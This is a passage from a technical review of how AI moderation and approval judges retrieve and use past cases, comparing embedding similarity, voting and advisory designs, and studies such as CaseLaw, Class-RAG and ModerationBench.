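A stored case may contain only the original text and its outcome. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote cases for AI judges that decide refund and insurance requests. Each case is a fact sheet with a few fields, such as the days since purchase, and ends with the decision. Anything left out of the stored text cannot affect the later steps. If a platform stored the padlock reply without the user's message, it would lose the only evidence about who owned the lock.

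A case can also be stored as a list of factors, as in the formal models of precedent. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, which goes back to legal reasoning programs of the 1990s. A computer can compare two lists of factors exactly, but with those older programs people had to identify the factors by hand.

An embedding model turns the stored text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most designs use a general-purpose embedding model unchanged. Some safety filters need no separate model because they compare the internal activations of the language model they protect. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) traces this approach through several recent systems.

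The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding model produces only two numbers per text. It gives (4, 3) for the hobbyist's padlock reply, (3, 4) for the reply about the neighbor's shed and (0, 5) for the advice on lifting a patio door. All three vectors have length 5, so the padlock reply has a cosine of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 with the shed reply and 15/25 = 0.60 with the patio door advice. The shed reply therefore ranks as the closest match to the padlock reply, even though its lock belonged to someone else.

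### Ranking the stored cases

The system keeps the k cases with the highest similarity. Recent designs set k between 3 and 16, and many also restrict which cases can be retrieved. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) retrieve five cases. For Reddit comments, they use only cases from the same community, because each community has its own rules.

In one set-up, the retrieved cases also limit the possible answers. The judge can choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the retrieved comments broke. If none of the five retrieved comments broke the right rule, the judge cannot name that rule, even if its text clearly covers the comment being judged.

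Wording strongly influences the ranking. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a check in an AI agent system that was supposed to catch rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The check raised an alarm when the cosine similarity between the old and new texts fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 rewrites Frias tested that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions scored 0.9608.

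One word can reverse an instruction's meaning, even though a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes embedding models' trouble with such reversals to how the models learn. They represent a word by the words that tend to surround it, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

Frias's test sets were small and came from one project, and the results varied by embedding model. When Frias held word overlap equal, the best two of nine configurations separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But using the audit's best model in the deployed check did not fix the check, because word overlap varies in real rewrites.

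Legal texts pose a similar difficulty. *LegalPincite* (2026), a dataset for testing legal search, pairs queries with the paragraphs relevant to them. For about 67% of the queries analyzed, some irrelevant paragraph matched the query's wording more closely than the relevant one did. That comparison counted shared word sequences rather than using embeddings, so a good embedding search may do better.

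A near-copy with the opposite meaning does little harm as a search result. A judge that reads both texts can notice the difference, and a similar case with the opposite outcome may be the most useful one to see. The harm comes when a program treats a high score as proof that a case applies. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) writes that rule as

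accept c for target q if cos(q, c) ≥ τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold. Besides negation, the rule is vulnerable to edits that swap who did what to whom. "The landlord locked out the tenant" and "the tenant locked out the landlord" contain the same words.

### Judging whether a retrieved case applies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether six language models could find the differences that justify distinguishing a precedent. They used 253 pairs of artificial trade-secret cases for each task, with four factors per case, and gave the models a chart showing how each factor supports broader legal concerns. All six listed every difference that could weaken the precedent. But the five models that reason before answering found exactly the right set of significant differences in only 11% to 34% of pairs, and the sixth never did.

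In this test, a difference is significant if nothing else in the new case makes up for it. Suppose the flagged reply about the neighbor's shed gave numbered steps, and a new reply about a colleague's locker gives none but links to a video of the whole technique. The concern in both cases is whether a reader could carry out the break-in, and the video makes up for the missing steps, so the difference is not significant.

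The models date from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. The scoring was also strict, since one missed or extra factor made an answer wrong. But the models received ready-made factors and a chart of how they relate, whereas an AI judge has to find the deciding features in ordinary prose. A judge that can describe how two cases differ may still misjudge whether the difference matters, which is a reason to test weighing separately.

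### Advisory, binding and voting designs

Retrieved cases can lead to a verdict in three main ways. In an advisory design, the judge reads the cases alongside the policy text and makes its own decision. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) treats precedents as binding. The judge only identifies which cases apply, and a program adopts their most common outcome. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) decides the verdict by a vote among the cases' outcomes, without a language-model judge.

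| Design | What a language model decides | What fixes the verdict | If no retrieved case applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The verdict itself | The model's reading of policy and cases | The model relies on the policy text |
| Binding, as in Case Law Grounding | Which cases apply | The most common outcome among the accepted cases | The closest case's outcome wins |
| Voting, as in CaseLaw | Nothing after retrieval | The most common outcome among the sufficiently similar cases | A person decides |

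Yao and colleagues' set-up is a current example of an advisory design. The instructions tell the judge to apply the written criteria to the verified facts. In their main experiment, a lookup tool returns three past cases under the heading "Similar past cases (from the database)". The judge answers APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason. The instructions do not specify how much weight to give the cases, or what to do if a recorded decision seems to contradict the criteria.

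Meta built an earlier version of this arrangement, *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), to judge whether prompts to generative AI systems are safe. It stores about 7,000 example prompts, each with a label and a short explanation written by a larger model. For each new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. The judge therefore always sees both outcomes and must decide which pair the prompt resembles more. Its instructions refer to the examples and include no detailed policy. Meta trained the judge, a small language model, specifically to use such examples.

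Class-RAG's main attraction is that new examples take effect without retraining. Chen and colleagues tested it on a collection of prompts unlike its training data, measuring performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.229 with only the original library and 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples, some of them from the same collection as the test prompts.

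Poorly matched examples can be worse than none. The system's average score across clean and deliberately garbled versions of the same prompts was 0.303 with no examples, 0.235 with four from the original library and 0.677 with four from the enlarged one. Eight examples raised the average to 0.721 but made the input longer.

Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The judge then flagged more than 99% of the safe prompts but cleared only 12% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the 12% figure to the underlying model's safety training. The retrieved labels determined nearly every verdict on safe prompts, even though they did not formally bind the judge.

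### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang compared past cases with written rules on two tasks. In one, the judge decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus, and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct in personal conflicts. In the other, the judge rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 on behalf of one of two groups of raters. Members of both groups had seen toxic posts, but only one group's members had been targets of them. The reference answers were the moderators' actual decisions and each group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

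In the rules condition, the judge received the community's published guidelines, or a list of signs of toxicity, and gave a verdict. In the cases condition, it received no rules. A search returned the 15 nearest past cases, and the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, received a separate prompt for each. The prompt contained the target, the past comment and that comment's outcome, and the model answered "relevant" or "not relevant".

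A program then adopted the most common outcome among the relevant cases, using the closest case's outcome to break ties. If the model rejected all 15 cases, the program also treated that as a tie, so the closest case still determined the verdict. Unlike a court that distinguishes every precedent, the model could not then reach its own decision.

With the language model, using cases was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate than using rules in four of the five groups. When people chose the relevant cases, the gain was 16.0 to 23.3 points, again in four groups. The fifth group showed no significant difference.

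Some of the advantage comes from how Chen and Zhang defined a right answer. The Reddit precedents and the reference answers were both decisions by the same communities' moderators, who often enforce unwritten norms that past decisions can reveal. The result is therefore good evidence that cases help a judge predict what a community's moderators will do, but weaker evidence that they help it follow the written policy. Both groups of toxicity raters also shared one list of rules, so the rules could not reflect any difference between the groups.

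The samples were small too. People judged 60 Reddit comments in each condition: 30 from r/AmItheAsshole, 20 from r/Games and 10 from r/Coronavirus.

The test for relevance was loose by legal standards. The prompt described a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment". The model also saw the past outcome before answering, so it could have decided how to judge the new comment first and then accepted the cases whose outcomes matched. If so, the precedents would not have constrained its verdict.

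Chen and Zhang plot two reference lines. The nearest-neighbor line shows the accuracy from similarity alone, without any selection among the retrieved cases. A judge has to beat this line to justify 15 model calls per verdict. The oracle line shows the accuracy that perfect selection from the same cases could achieve. It is a loose upper bound for a keep-or-remove decision, since a perfect selector fails only if all 15 cases have the wrong outcome.

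They also estimated the effect of k, at values of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, by discarding selected cases that a smaller search would not have returned. Accuracy rose with k in most groups, though at different rates. This is a fair simulation for the language model, because it judged each case in a separate prompt. People, however, saw all 15 cases on one screen and might have chosen differently if they had seen only three.

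After marking which of the 15 cases applied, participants also gave their own verdict on the target and were free to ignore the cases. Surprisingly, in the four groups where binding precedents beat the rules, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on the rules. Participants had read the cases and picked out the relevant ones, so the gain came from letting those cases decide the outcome. Chen and Zhang had already pointed out that showing someone a case does not ensure that they use it.

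They tested this only on people, because they could not fit all the precedents into a single prompt for the language model. A current model could take all fifteen comments in one prompt. The result may not carry over to AI judges, because Class-RAG's judge followed retrieved labels closely without being bound by them, although Meta had trained it to use examples.

Chen and Zhang compared cases with rules but never gave a judge both, so their results don't show whether precedents add anything for a judge that already has the policy text, or whether adding the text would correct errors caused by the precedents.

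### CaseLaw

CaseLaw removes the language model from the decision itself. Lu and colleagues built it at Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social network, to moderate posts that stir up hostility between men and women. Such posts often use sarcasm or blame a whole group, and may contain no abusive words.

A model called NoteCap first turns each post into five fields: suspicious passages quoted word for word, the core claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression. The passages are quoted because a summary can drop or soften the phrase that makes a post hostile. An embedding model then converts the combined fields into a vector. Stored cases go through the same process, and each also has a label, a reason and its own similarity threshold.

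Lu and colleagues set the thresholds by measuring how often the system caught violating posts and flagged safe ones at different values. Cases whose hostility is only implied get higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts.

For a new post, the system retrieves the 16 nearest cases. Case i, with similarity sᵢ and threshold τᵢ, may vote if sᵢ ≥ τᵢ. Each eligible case casts one vote for its own label, and the verdict is

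ŷ = arg max over ℓ of (n_ℓ, s̄_ℓ),

where n_ℓ is the number of votes for label ℓ and s̄_ℓ is the average similarity of the cases that cast them. The program compares vote counts first and uses average similarity only to break ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person. The stored reasons are available to auditors but have no effect on the vote.

An invented vote on the padlock reply, with five retrieved cases, shows how much can depend on a threshold.

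| Stored case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor's shed | Violation | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Cyclist's lost key | Compliant | 0.88 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Colleague's locker | Violation | 0.86 | 0.90 | No |
| Locksmithing student | Compliant | 0.84 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Employer's filing cabinet | Violation | 0.79 | 0.75 | Yes |

The vote is tied at two each. The compliant cases have an average similarity of (0.88 + 0.84)/2 = 0.86, and the violations have (0.91 + 0.79)/2 = 0.85, so the system clears the reply. If the locker case had a threshold of 0.85, it would also vote, and the system would flag the reply by three votes to two. Neither calculation includes who owns the padlock. A judge in a binding design could have rejected the shed, locker and cabinet cases on the basis of ownership.

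Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 5,000 posts that moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that receive it. These are the averages over the four levels under the platform's original policy:

| System | How it decides | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A language model reads the policy | 49.8% | 49.8% |
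| Llama Guard | A ready-made safety model, with its categories matched to the four levels | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Few-shot | A language model reads retrieved examples | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuned | A language model trained on the labeled posts | 77.2% | 76.6% |
| Class-RAG | A fine-tuned model reads the policy and retrieved examples | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| CaseLaw | Stored cases vote | 84.6% | 83.9% |

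CaseLaw's lead in recall was largest on high-risk posts, where it reached 90.1% and Class-RAG reached 78.3%, and smallest on low-risk posts, at 1.5 points. It also led on CoPro, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, with an average precision of 90.0% against 84.8% for Class-RAG.

The comparison with the few-shot system comes closest to testing voting versus an advisory judge, because both systems started with the same library of cases. But the few-shot judge was a mid-sized open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B, so the 20-point gap is little evidence of how the strongest current models would do with the same cases. CaseLaw also had thresholds tuned on thousands of posts from the same platform.

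Much of CaseLaw's performance comes from how it represents posts. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, voting on the raw text gave 66.0% precision and 68.8% recall for the safe ones. Voting on ordinary summaries raised these figures to 73.0% and 74.5%, and using NoteCap's fields raised them to 85.6% and 88.0%. Xiaohongshu trained NoteCap on a large set of 100,000 annotated posts. Lu and colleagues still call the system training-free because later policy changes require no further training, only new labels on the affected cases.

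Once the fields are fixed, the remaining steps are arithmetic, so the system is highly consistent. When NoteCap extracted the fields, the same five cases ranked closest to each post in all five runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol extracted them, the closest five changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones.

The quality of the vote depends on the case library. Lu and colleagues found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. A policy team with a few hundred decided cases would probably get poor results. Common labels can also win because the library contains more cases with those labels. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Near-duplicates also caused problems, since several copies of one decision can outvote a more relevant case.

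These results count posts that the system refers to a person as misses, which lowers recall but not precision. Lu and colleagues don't report how many posts it referred, but the average recall of 83.9% implies that the referral rate, averaged over the four risk levels, was at most about 16%.

### Deciding without the policy text

CaseLaw's vote does not use the policy text, and neither does the cases condition in Case Law Grounding. The policy still affects the verdict indirectly, because moderators applied it when they decided the stored cases. But the system has only their decisions, so it cannot check the policy text when no stored case fits the new one.

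One drawback of deciding by a vote of stored cases is that the system can't explain a verdict by citing a rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks its AI judges to quote the exact policy passages behind each decision, including decisions to leave a post up. A quotation doesn't prove that the passage caused the verdict, but the user can dispute it and the policy team can check it. A voting system can list the cases that voted and the reasons stored with them, but those reasons concern other people's posts. To appeal, a user would have to show that their post differs from those posts in a way that matters under a policy the system was never given.

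A new clause has no effect on the vote until the library contains cases that reflect it. If a chatbot company banned instructions for disabling alarm systems, an advisory judge could apply the ban the same day. A voting system would need someone to write or find examples first, and to relabel any old cases that allowed such instructions.

The policy text can also limit how far a precedent reaches. Under the result model, a judge need not follow a precedent if the new case has even one new factor favoring the other side. A similarity threshold does not check for such factors. Referral to a person helps when a target resembles nothing in the library, but a target is more dangerous when it closely resembles many stored cases and differs from all of them in one deciding feature. For example, if a policy exempts locksmiths who have verified their license, a verified locksmith's exchange may look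 almost identical to dozens of violations. An advisory judge can at least read the exemption, while the voting system would flag the reply without indicating any uncertainty.

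## Comparing policy text, past cases and both together

Case Law Grounding never gave a judge rules and cases together. Two experiments from autumn 2026 come closer to this. One compares a full policy with past moderation decisions, and the other adds past decisions to a fixed set of rules.

### A full policy or past decisions

For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench, a test set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. It has four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled, unlabeled posts that closely resemble labeled ones, and posts from verified organizations such as news outlets, which the researchers expected to be safe. Two of the authors judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

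The random posts come closest to everyday moderation, where violations are rare. These are the results for the three judges that handled examples best:

| Judge | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Past decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | Past decisions | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
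| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Past decisions | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own service had an F1 score of 0.22 on the same posts. It made no false alarms but missed nearly all the violations.

These scores are based on very few violations. The published rates are consistent with 24 violating posts in total, and Gemini caught 16 of them with either input. It raised 13 false alarms with the full policy and 14 with past decisions, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.59 comes from a single post. The other groups contain hundreds of violations and are better evidence that the two inputs perform about equally. On the labeled posts and their near neighbors, switching inputs changed each of these judges' F1 scores by at most 0.03.

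Gemma 4's F1 scores on the random posts were similar, but its behavior changed considerably. With past decisions, it caught about 22 violations instead of 16, while its false alarms rose from about 22 to 48. GPT-5.6 changed in the same direction. Both judges flagged posts more readily, which is a change of operating point. F1 alone is not enough to determine whether they also became better at telling violations from safe posts.

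The condition with past decisions also included some policy text. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt kept Bluesky's short definitions of the labels, totaling 242 words. Majumdar and colleagues removed 1,574 words of community guidelines and 1,198 words of detailed rules because the examples, many with images, took up so much space. The experiment therefore compares adding guidelines and rules to the definitions with adding past decisions to them. No judge received past decisions with the full policy or without the definitions.

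Both additions helped the best judges, especially the detailed rules, which roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Majumdar and colleagues had to reconstruct some of these rules because Bluesky does not publish its instructions to human moderators. They used a Claude model to write policy points from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

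Several weaker open-weight judges did worse with past decisions than with the full policy, perhaps partly because of the set-up. These judges could not fit all the examples into one prompt, so Majumdar and colleagues used separate calls for sexual, graphic and hostile content and flagged a post if any of the three calls did. This gives a judge three chances to flag a safe post by mistake. If each call wrongly flagged 2% of safe posts, independently of the others, the combined judge would wrongly flag 5.9%. The same problem applies to Gemma 4, but probably not to GPT-5.6, because the calls were split to accommodate open-weight models.

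### Choosing which past decisions to show

Majumdar and colleagues chose the past decisions in three ways, each time taking ten posts for each of nine violation labels. "Random" examples were drawn at random, "prototypical" examples were the posts closest to the label's average embedding, and "contextual" examples were the posts most similar to the target. Every version also included ten safe posts.

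On the random posts, most judges did best with prototypical examples and worst with the most similar ones. Averaged over ten judges, the share of safe posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. Many of the errors involved the label "rude", which accounted for 523 false alarms with prototypical examples and 1,247 with the most similar ones. Llama 4 flagged 49.2% of random posts when given the most similar examples. Gemini stayed below 6% with all three kinds.

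Examples were also expensive. This is what it cost to run the two commercial judges on the benchmark:

| Input | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | $41 | $63 |
| Prototypical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Most similar examples | $494 | $2,553 |

Gemini costs about one cent per post with the full policy and 12 cents with the most similar examples. Using the same examples for every post costs less because a system can process them once and reuse the result. Many of the examples included images, so a platform that stores only short texts would pay much less. Google's interface also blocked 11.4% of the labeled posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained only policy text. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that explicit example images set off the filter.

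### Adding precedents while the rules stay the same

Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability without generating text. In their main comparison, the judge always received every applicable rule and could answer with any of them or with "no rules broken". The only difference was whether it also received the five most similar past decisions.

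A verdict counts as an exact match if the judge names the same rule as the reference answer, or correctly says that no rule was broken. PluRule is a set of Reddit comments that pairs each violating comment with a compliant one from the same discussion. HateModerate tests 41 parts of Facebook's policy on hate speech.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
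|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Before rounding, Jev's gains are 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 percentage points. The 5.20-point gain is on PluRule, where a judge that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. On the test set, Jev scored below 50% with rules alone and only slightly above it with precedents. The task is hard for other models too. GPT-5.2, which reasons before answering, scored 55.0% when given only the comment.

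In the six large communities, Jev improved by naming the right rule for 62.3% of violating comments, up from 37.1%. Its accuracy on the compliant half of the comments stayed near 68%, whereas it would have fallen if Jev had only become stricter.

The precedents in this test came from the same pool as the targets, excluding only the target's own pair. Mazzoni and Failla therefore repeated the test with precedents from a separate training set, using a fuller version of Jev's prompt. The gains were 11.4 and 12.9 points on two held-out sets, so the shared pool does not explain the result. The smaller gain on the full PluRule test set may be due to a shortage of good precedents, because many of its communities have few decided cases.

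Laya benefited much less. Its score fell by 1.4 points in the large communities and rose by 1.4 on the test set. On HateModerate it gained 9.3 points, but from a very low base. With rules alone, it flagged every violating sentence and nearly every compliant one. The precedents helped it choose among the 41 policies but did not stop it from flagging nearly everything.

### The effect of a shorter list of answers

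Jev scored highest on the two Reddit tests when it used precedents without any written rules, reaching 72.5% in the large communities and 58.3% on the test set. But this was the set-up in which the retrieved cases limit the possible answers, and a shorter list can raise the score without improving the judge's understanding.

A hypothetical judge that guesses at random shows why. With ten rules and "no rules broken" to choose from, it is right one time in eleven, or 9%. If the list has only one retrieved rule and "no rules broken", the judge is right on half of the compliant comments. On violating comments, it can be right only if the retrieved rule is the correct one. Mazzoni and Failla report how often the correct rule was retrieved for each type of rule, and the weighted average for the PluRule test set is about 42%. The judge therefore gets 21% of violating comments right and about 36%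 of all comments, four times its earlier score.

The drawback is that Jev could not name the right rule for the other 58% of violations. On the test set, it correctly judged 90.0% of compliant comments but named the correct rule for only 26.5% of violating ones. With the full list of written rules and precedents, it correctly judged 63.2% of compliant comments and named the correct rule for 43.9% of violating ones. A platform that has to tell users which rule they broke might prefer the judge with the full list, despite its lower overall score.

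In the six large communities, however, Jev named the right rule for 63.9% of violations with the short list, slightly more often than with the full list. These communities have many decided cases, so the right rule was probably on the short list more often.

Mazzoni and Failla ran another control on HateModerate to test whether Jev relied on the meaning of the policy names. They removed the written policy and replaced each policy's name in the precedents with an arbitrary code, always using the same code for the same policy. Jev scored 52.5% with the codes and 50.9% with the real names. It was also better with the codes at deciding whether a sentence broke any policy (83.3% against 78.2%). The real names helped only with identifying which policy a violating sentence broke, where Jev scored 44.1% with names and 40.7% with codes.

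Jev could do this well by giving each sentence the same code that similar sentences had been given. High accuracy with precedents is therefore weak evidence that a judge is applying the policy.

### What the policy text adds to the cases

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, compared text, cases and both together. Their judges sorted political texts into categories, and the equivalent of a policy was a codebook, the written definitions that social scientists give to people who label texts. The F1 scores for the larger of their two main models, Llama 3.3 70B, were:

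| Input | Protest reports (8 categories) | Political violence (12 categories) | Party platforms (49 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.443 |
| Codebook | 0.652 | 0.704 | 0.485 |
| Most similar examples | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.610 |
| Codebook and examples | 0.639 | 0.806 | 0.570 |

Adding examples to the codebook helped a great deal on two of the three tasks, but adding the codebook to the examples lowered the score in five of six comparisons across both models and raised it by 0.001 in the sixth. Mazzoni and Failla found the same pattern. When they kept the short list of answers and added the written rules to the precedents, Jev's exact matches fell from 72.5% to 71.1% in the large communities, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the test set and from 50.9% to 50.8% on HateModerate.

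A policy team would be mistaken to drop the policy text based on these tests, because they favor cases. As in Case Law Grounding, the examples and the reference answers come from the same annotation process, and the rules never change during the test.

The models may also make poor use of the text. Mishra and colleagues tested this by giving each category name the definition of a different category. Mistral 7B, their smaller model, followed the new definitions for only 11% of protest reports, 13% of violence reports and 3% of party-platform sentences. On every task, it followed the original meanings more often than the new ones. A judge that mostly ignores the codebook will gain little from it. Mistral 7B is small and old by current standards, and a stronger judge might follow the definitions more closely.

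Much of the benefit of examples did not require a language model. On the two tasks with large gains, Mishra and colleagues gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, which achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. Like Jev's success with arbitrary codes, this suggests that similar cases help largely because their labels are good predictions. That is useful for routine items, but the examples retrieved for a borderline case may have conflicting labels, or none of them may raise the same question.

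### Flagging more without telling cases apart better

Mazzoni and Failla tested whether seeing similar labeled posts helps a judge tell offensive posts from inoffensive ones or only changes how readily it flags posts. They used OLID and HateXplain, two collections of posts labeled for offensive language. The judge received no written policy. It gave the probability that a post was offensive, with or without seeing the five most similar labeled posts, and a probability above 0.5 counted as a flag.

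The measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen offensive post a higher probability of being offensive than a randomly chosen inoffensive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Moving the probability cutoff away from 0.5 changes how many posts the judge flags but doesn't change the AUROC.

| Judge and collection | Precedents | Posts flagged | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
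|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, OLID | No | 47.3% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 0.789 |
| Jev, OLID | Yes | 40.4% | 74.0% | 64.6% | 0.816 |
| Jev, HateXplain | No | 81.1% | 56.3% | 64.5% | 0.749 |
| Jev, HateXplain | Yes | 67.0% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Laya, OLID | No | 34.3% | 74.5% | 62.0% | 0.800 |
| Laya, OLID | Yes | 74.3% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 0.702 |
| Laya, HateXplain | No | 60.8% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 0.604 |
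| Laya, HateXplain | Yes | 97.4% | 43.3% | 59.3% | 0.515 |

Laya's results on HateXplain show how misleading F1 can be. Precedents raised its F1 by two points, but its AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. About 42% of the posts in this collection are offensive, so a judge that flagged every post would have an F1 of 59.2%. Laya flagged 97.4% of all posts and scored 59.3%.

Jev's accuracy on HateXplain rose by seven points, but its AUROC hardly changed. Most of the accuracy gain came from flagging fewer posts, and Mazzoni and Failla might have done about as well by raising the cutoff. On OLID, Jev became modestly better at telling offensive posts from inoffensive ones.

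### Why similar cases helped in one study and hurt in the other

Mazzoni and Failla also tested their judges on ModerationBench, after replacing the images with written captions. They pooled the four groups of posts, removed duplicates and unusable entries, and retrieved the five most similar posts from the remaining 3,689. There was again no written policy. Jev's AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.940 and its accuracy from 84.4% to 87.4%. Laya's AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.723, but its accuracy fell to 50.5% because it flagged too many posts.

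Majumdar and colleagues had used largely the same posts and found that the most similar examples were the worst kind. Neither team tested why the results differ, so the explanations below are inferences from how the two set-ups work.

One obvious difference is the balance of labels among the retrieved examples. Mazzoni and Failla took the five nearest posts whatever their labels, so if all five were safe, that was good evidence that the target was safe too. Majumdar and colleagues always retrieved ten posts for each of nine violation labels, and only ten safe ones. A harmless joke with one swear word would therefore come with ten similar posts labeled "rude", however many similar jokes moderators had left alone. The judge could learn nothing about the target from the number of violations among the examples, and the closer those violations were to the joke in wording, the more the joke would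 look like a violation too.

Mishra and colleagues tested something similar by retrieving either the nearest examples overall or the nearest two in every category. When the prompt also included the codebook, the nearest examples overall did better in five of six comparisons. But on the two tasks where examples helped most, even two per category beat the codebook alone. So using a fixed number per label can make similar examples less useful, but it doesn't fully explain why they made results worse on Bluesky.

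The choice of safe examples may matter more. Majumdar and colleagues took theirs from verified organizations, so the closest safe match for a crude joke might be a newspaper's post about comedy. The judge would see many crude posts that broke the rules and hardly any that were allowed. Mazzoni and Failla's pool also had ordinary safe posts, including several hundred that Majumdar and colleagues had originally selected because they resembled violations. These borderline posts show the judge where the limit lies, but a platform can't supply them if it didn't store the ones it left up.

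The two studies also took their past decisions from different people. Majumdar and colleagues used the verdicts of Bluesky's moderation service as examples but their own verdicts as the reference answers, and they judged about 16% of the service's labeled posts to be safe. In Mazzoni and Failla's version, the examples and the reference answers were both verdicts by Majumdar and colleagues, so the verdict on a similar post was a better guide to the right answer.

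Finally, the two teams measured success on different mixtures of posts. Only about 2.4% of the random posts were violations, so even a modest rise in flagging produced mostly false alarms. In the pooled version, 30% were violations. It also included many posts from news outlets and other organizations. These were all safe and probably similar to one another, which would have made them easy to recognize from their neighbors.

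### Few-shot examples and consistency

The experiments on precedents mostly measure accuracy. The best-known result on consistency is older and concerns a judge without a policy. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked models which of two chatbot answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time. When the researchers added three example judgments, one won by the first answer, one by the second and one tied, the figure rose to 77.5%.

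Zheng and colleagues warned that the more consistent verdicts might not be more accurate, and left the examples out of their default prompt. The longer prompt also cost four times as much. Each pair in this test consisted of two very similar answers by the same model, so a judge could have become more consistent just by declaring more ties. The examples made GPT-3.5 more consistent but switched its bias from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

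Later work on few-shot judges has looked mainly at accuracy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave small Qwen 3 models either seven worked comparisons, a written rubric or time to reason before answering. These are the accuracy figures for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, on two parts of a test that asks for the better of two answers:

| Set-up | Safety | Difficult chat |
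|---|---|---|
| No help | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| Seven examples | 91.7% | 69.4% |
| Written rubric | 95.3% | 68.9% |
| Reasoning | 87.7% | 78.8% |

The written rubric did best on the safety questions, which are the closest to policy judgments. It needed 1.3 times as much computation as giving the judge no help, while seven examples needed 7.6 times as much. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety verdicts depend on specific criteria, which a rubric can include. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better with examples than with the rubric, but it scored only 58.0% with them, not far above guessing.

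When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. They ran no consistency test with examples, so it is unclear whether examples would make a reasoning judge more consistent.

Small judges can respond very differently to the same examples. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), researchers added five annotated examples for each criterion to the prompts of four small models. Overall agreement with the reference verdicts rose by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 percentage points for three of them and fell by 0.2 for the fourth. The fourth model's agreement rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. With only 44 cases, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

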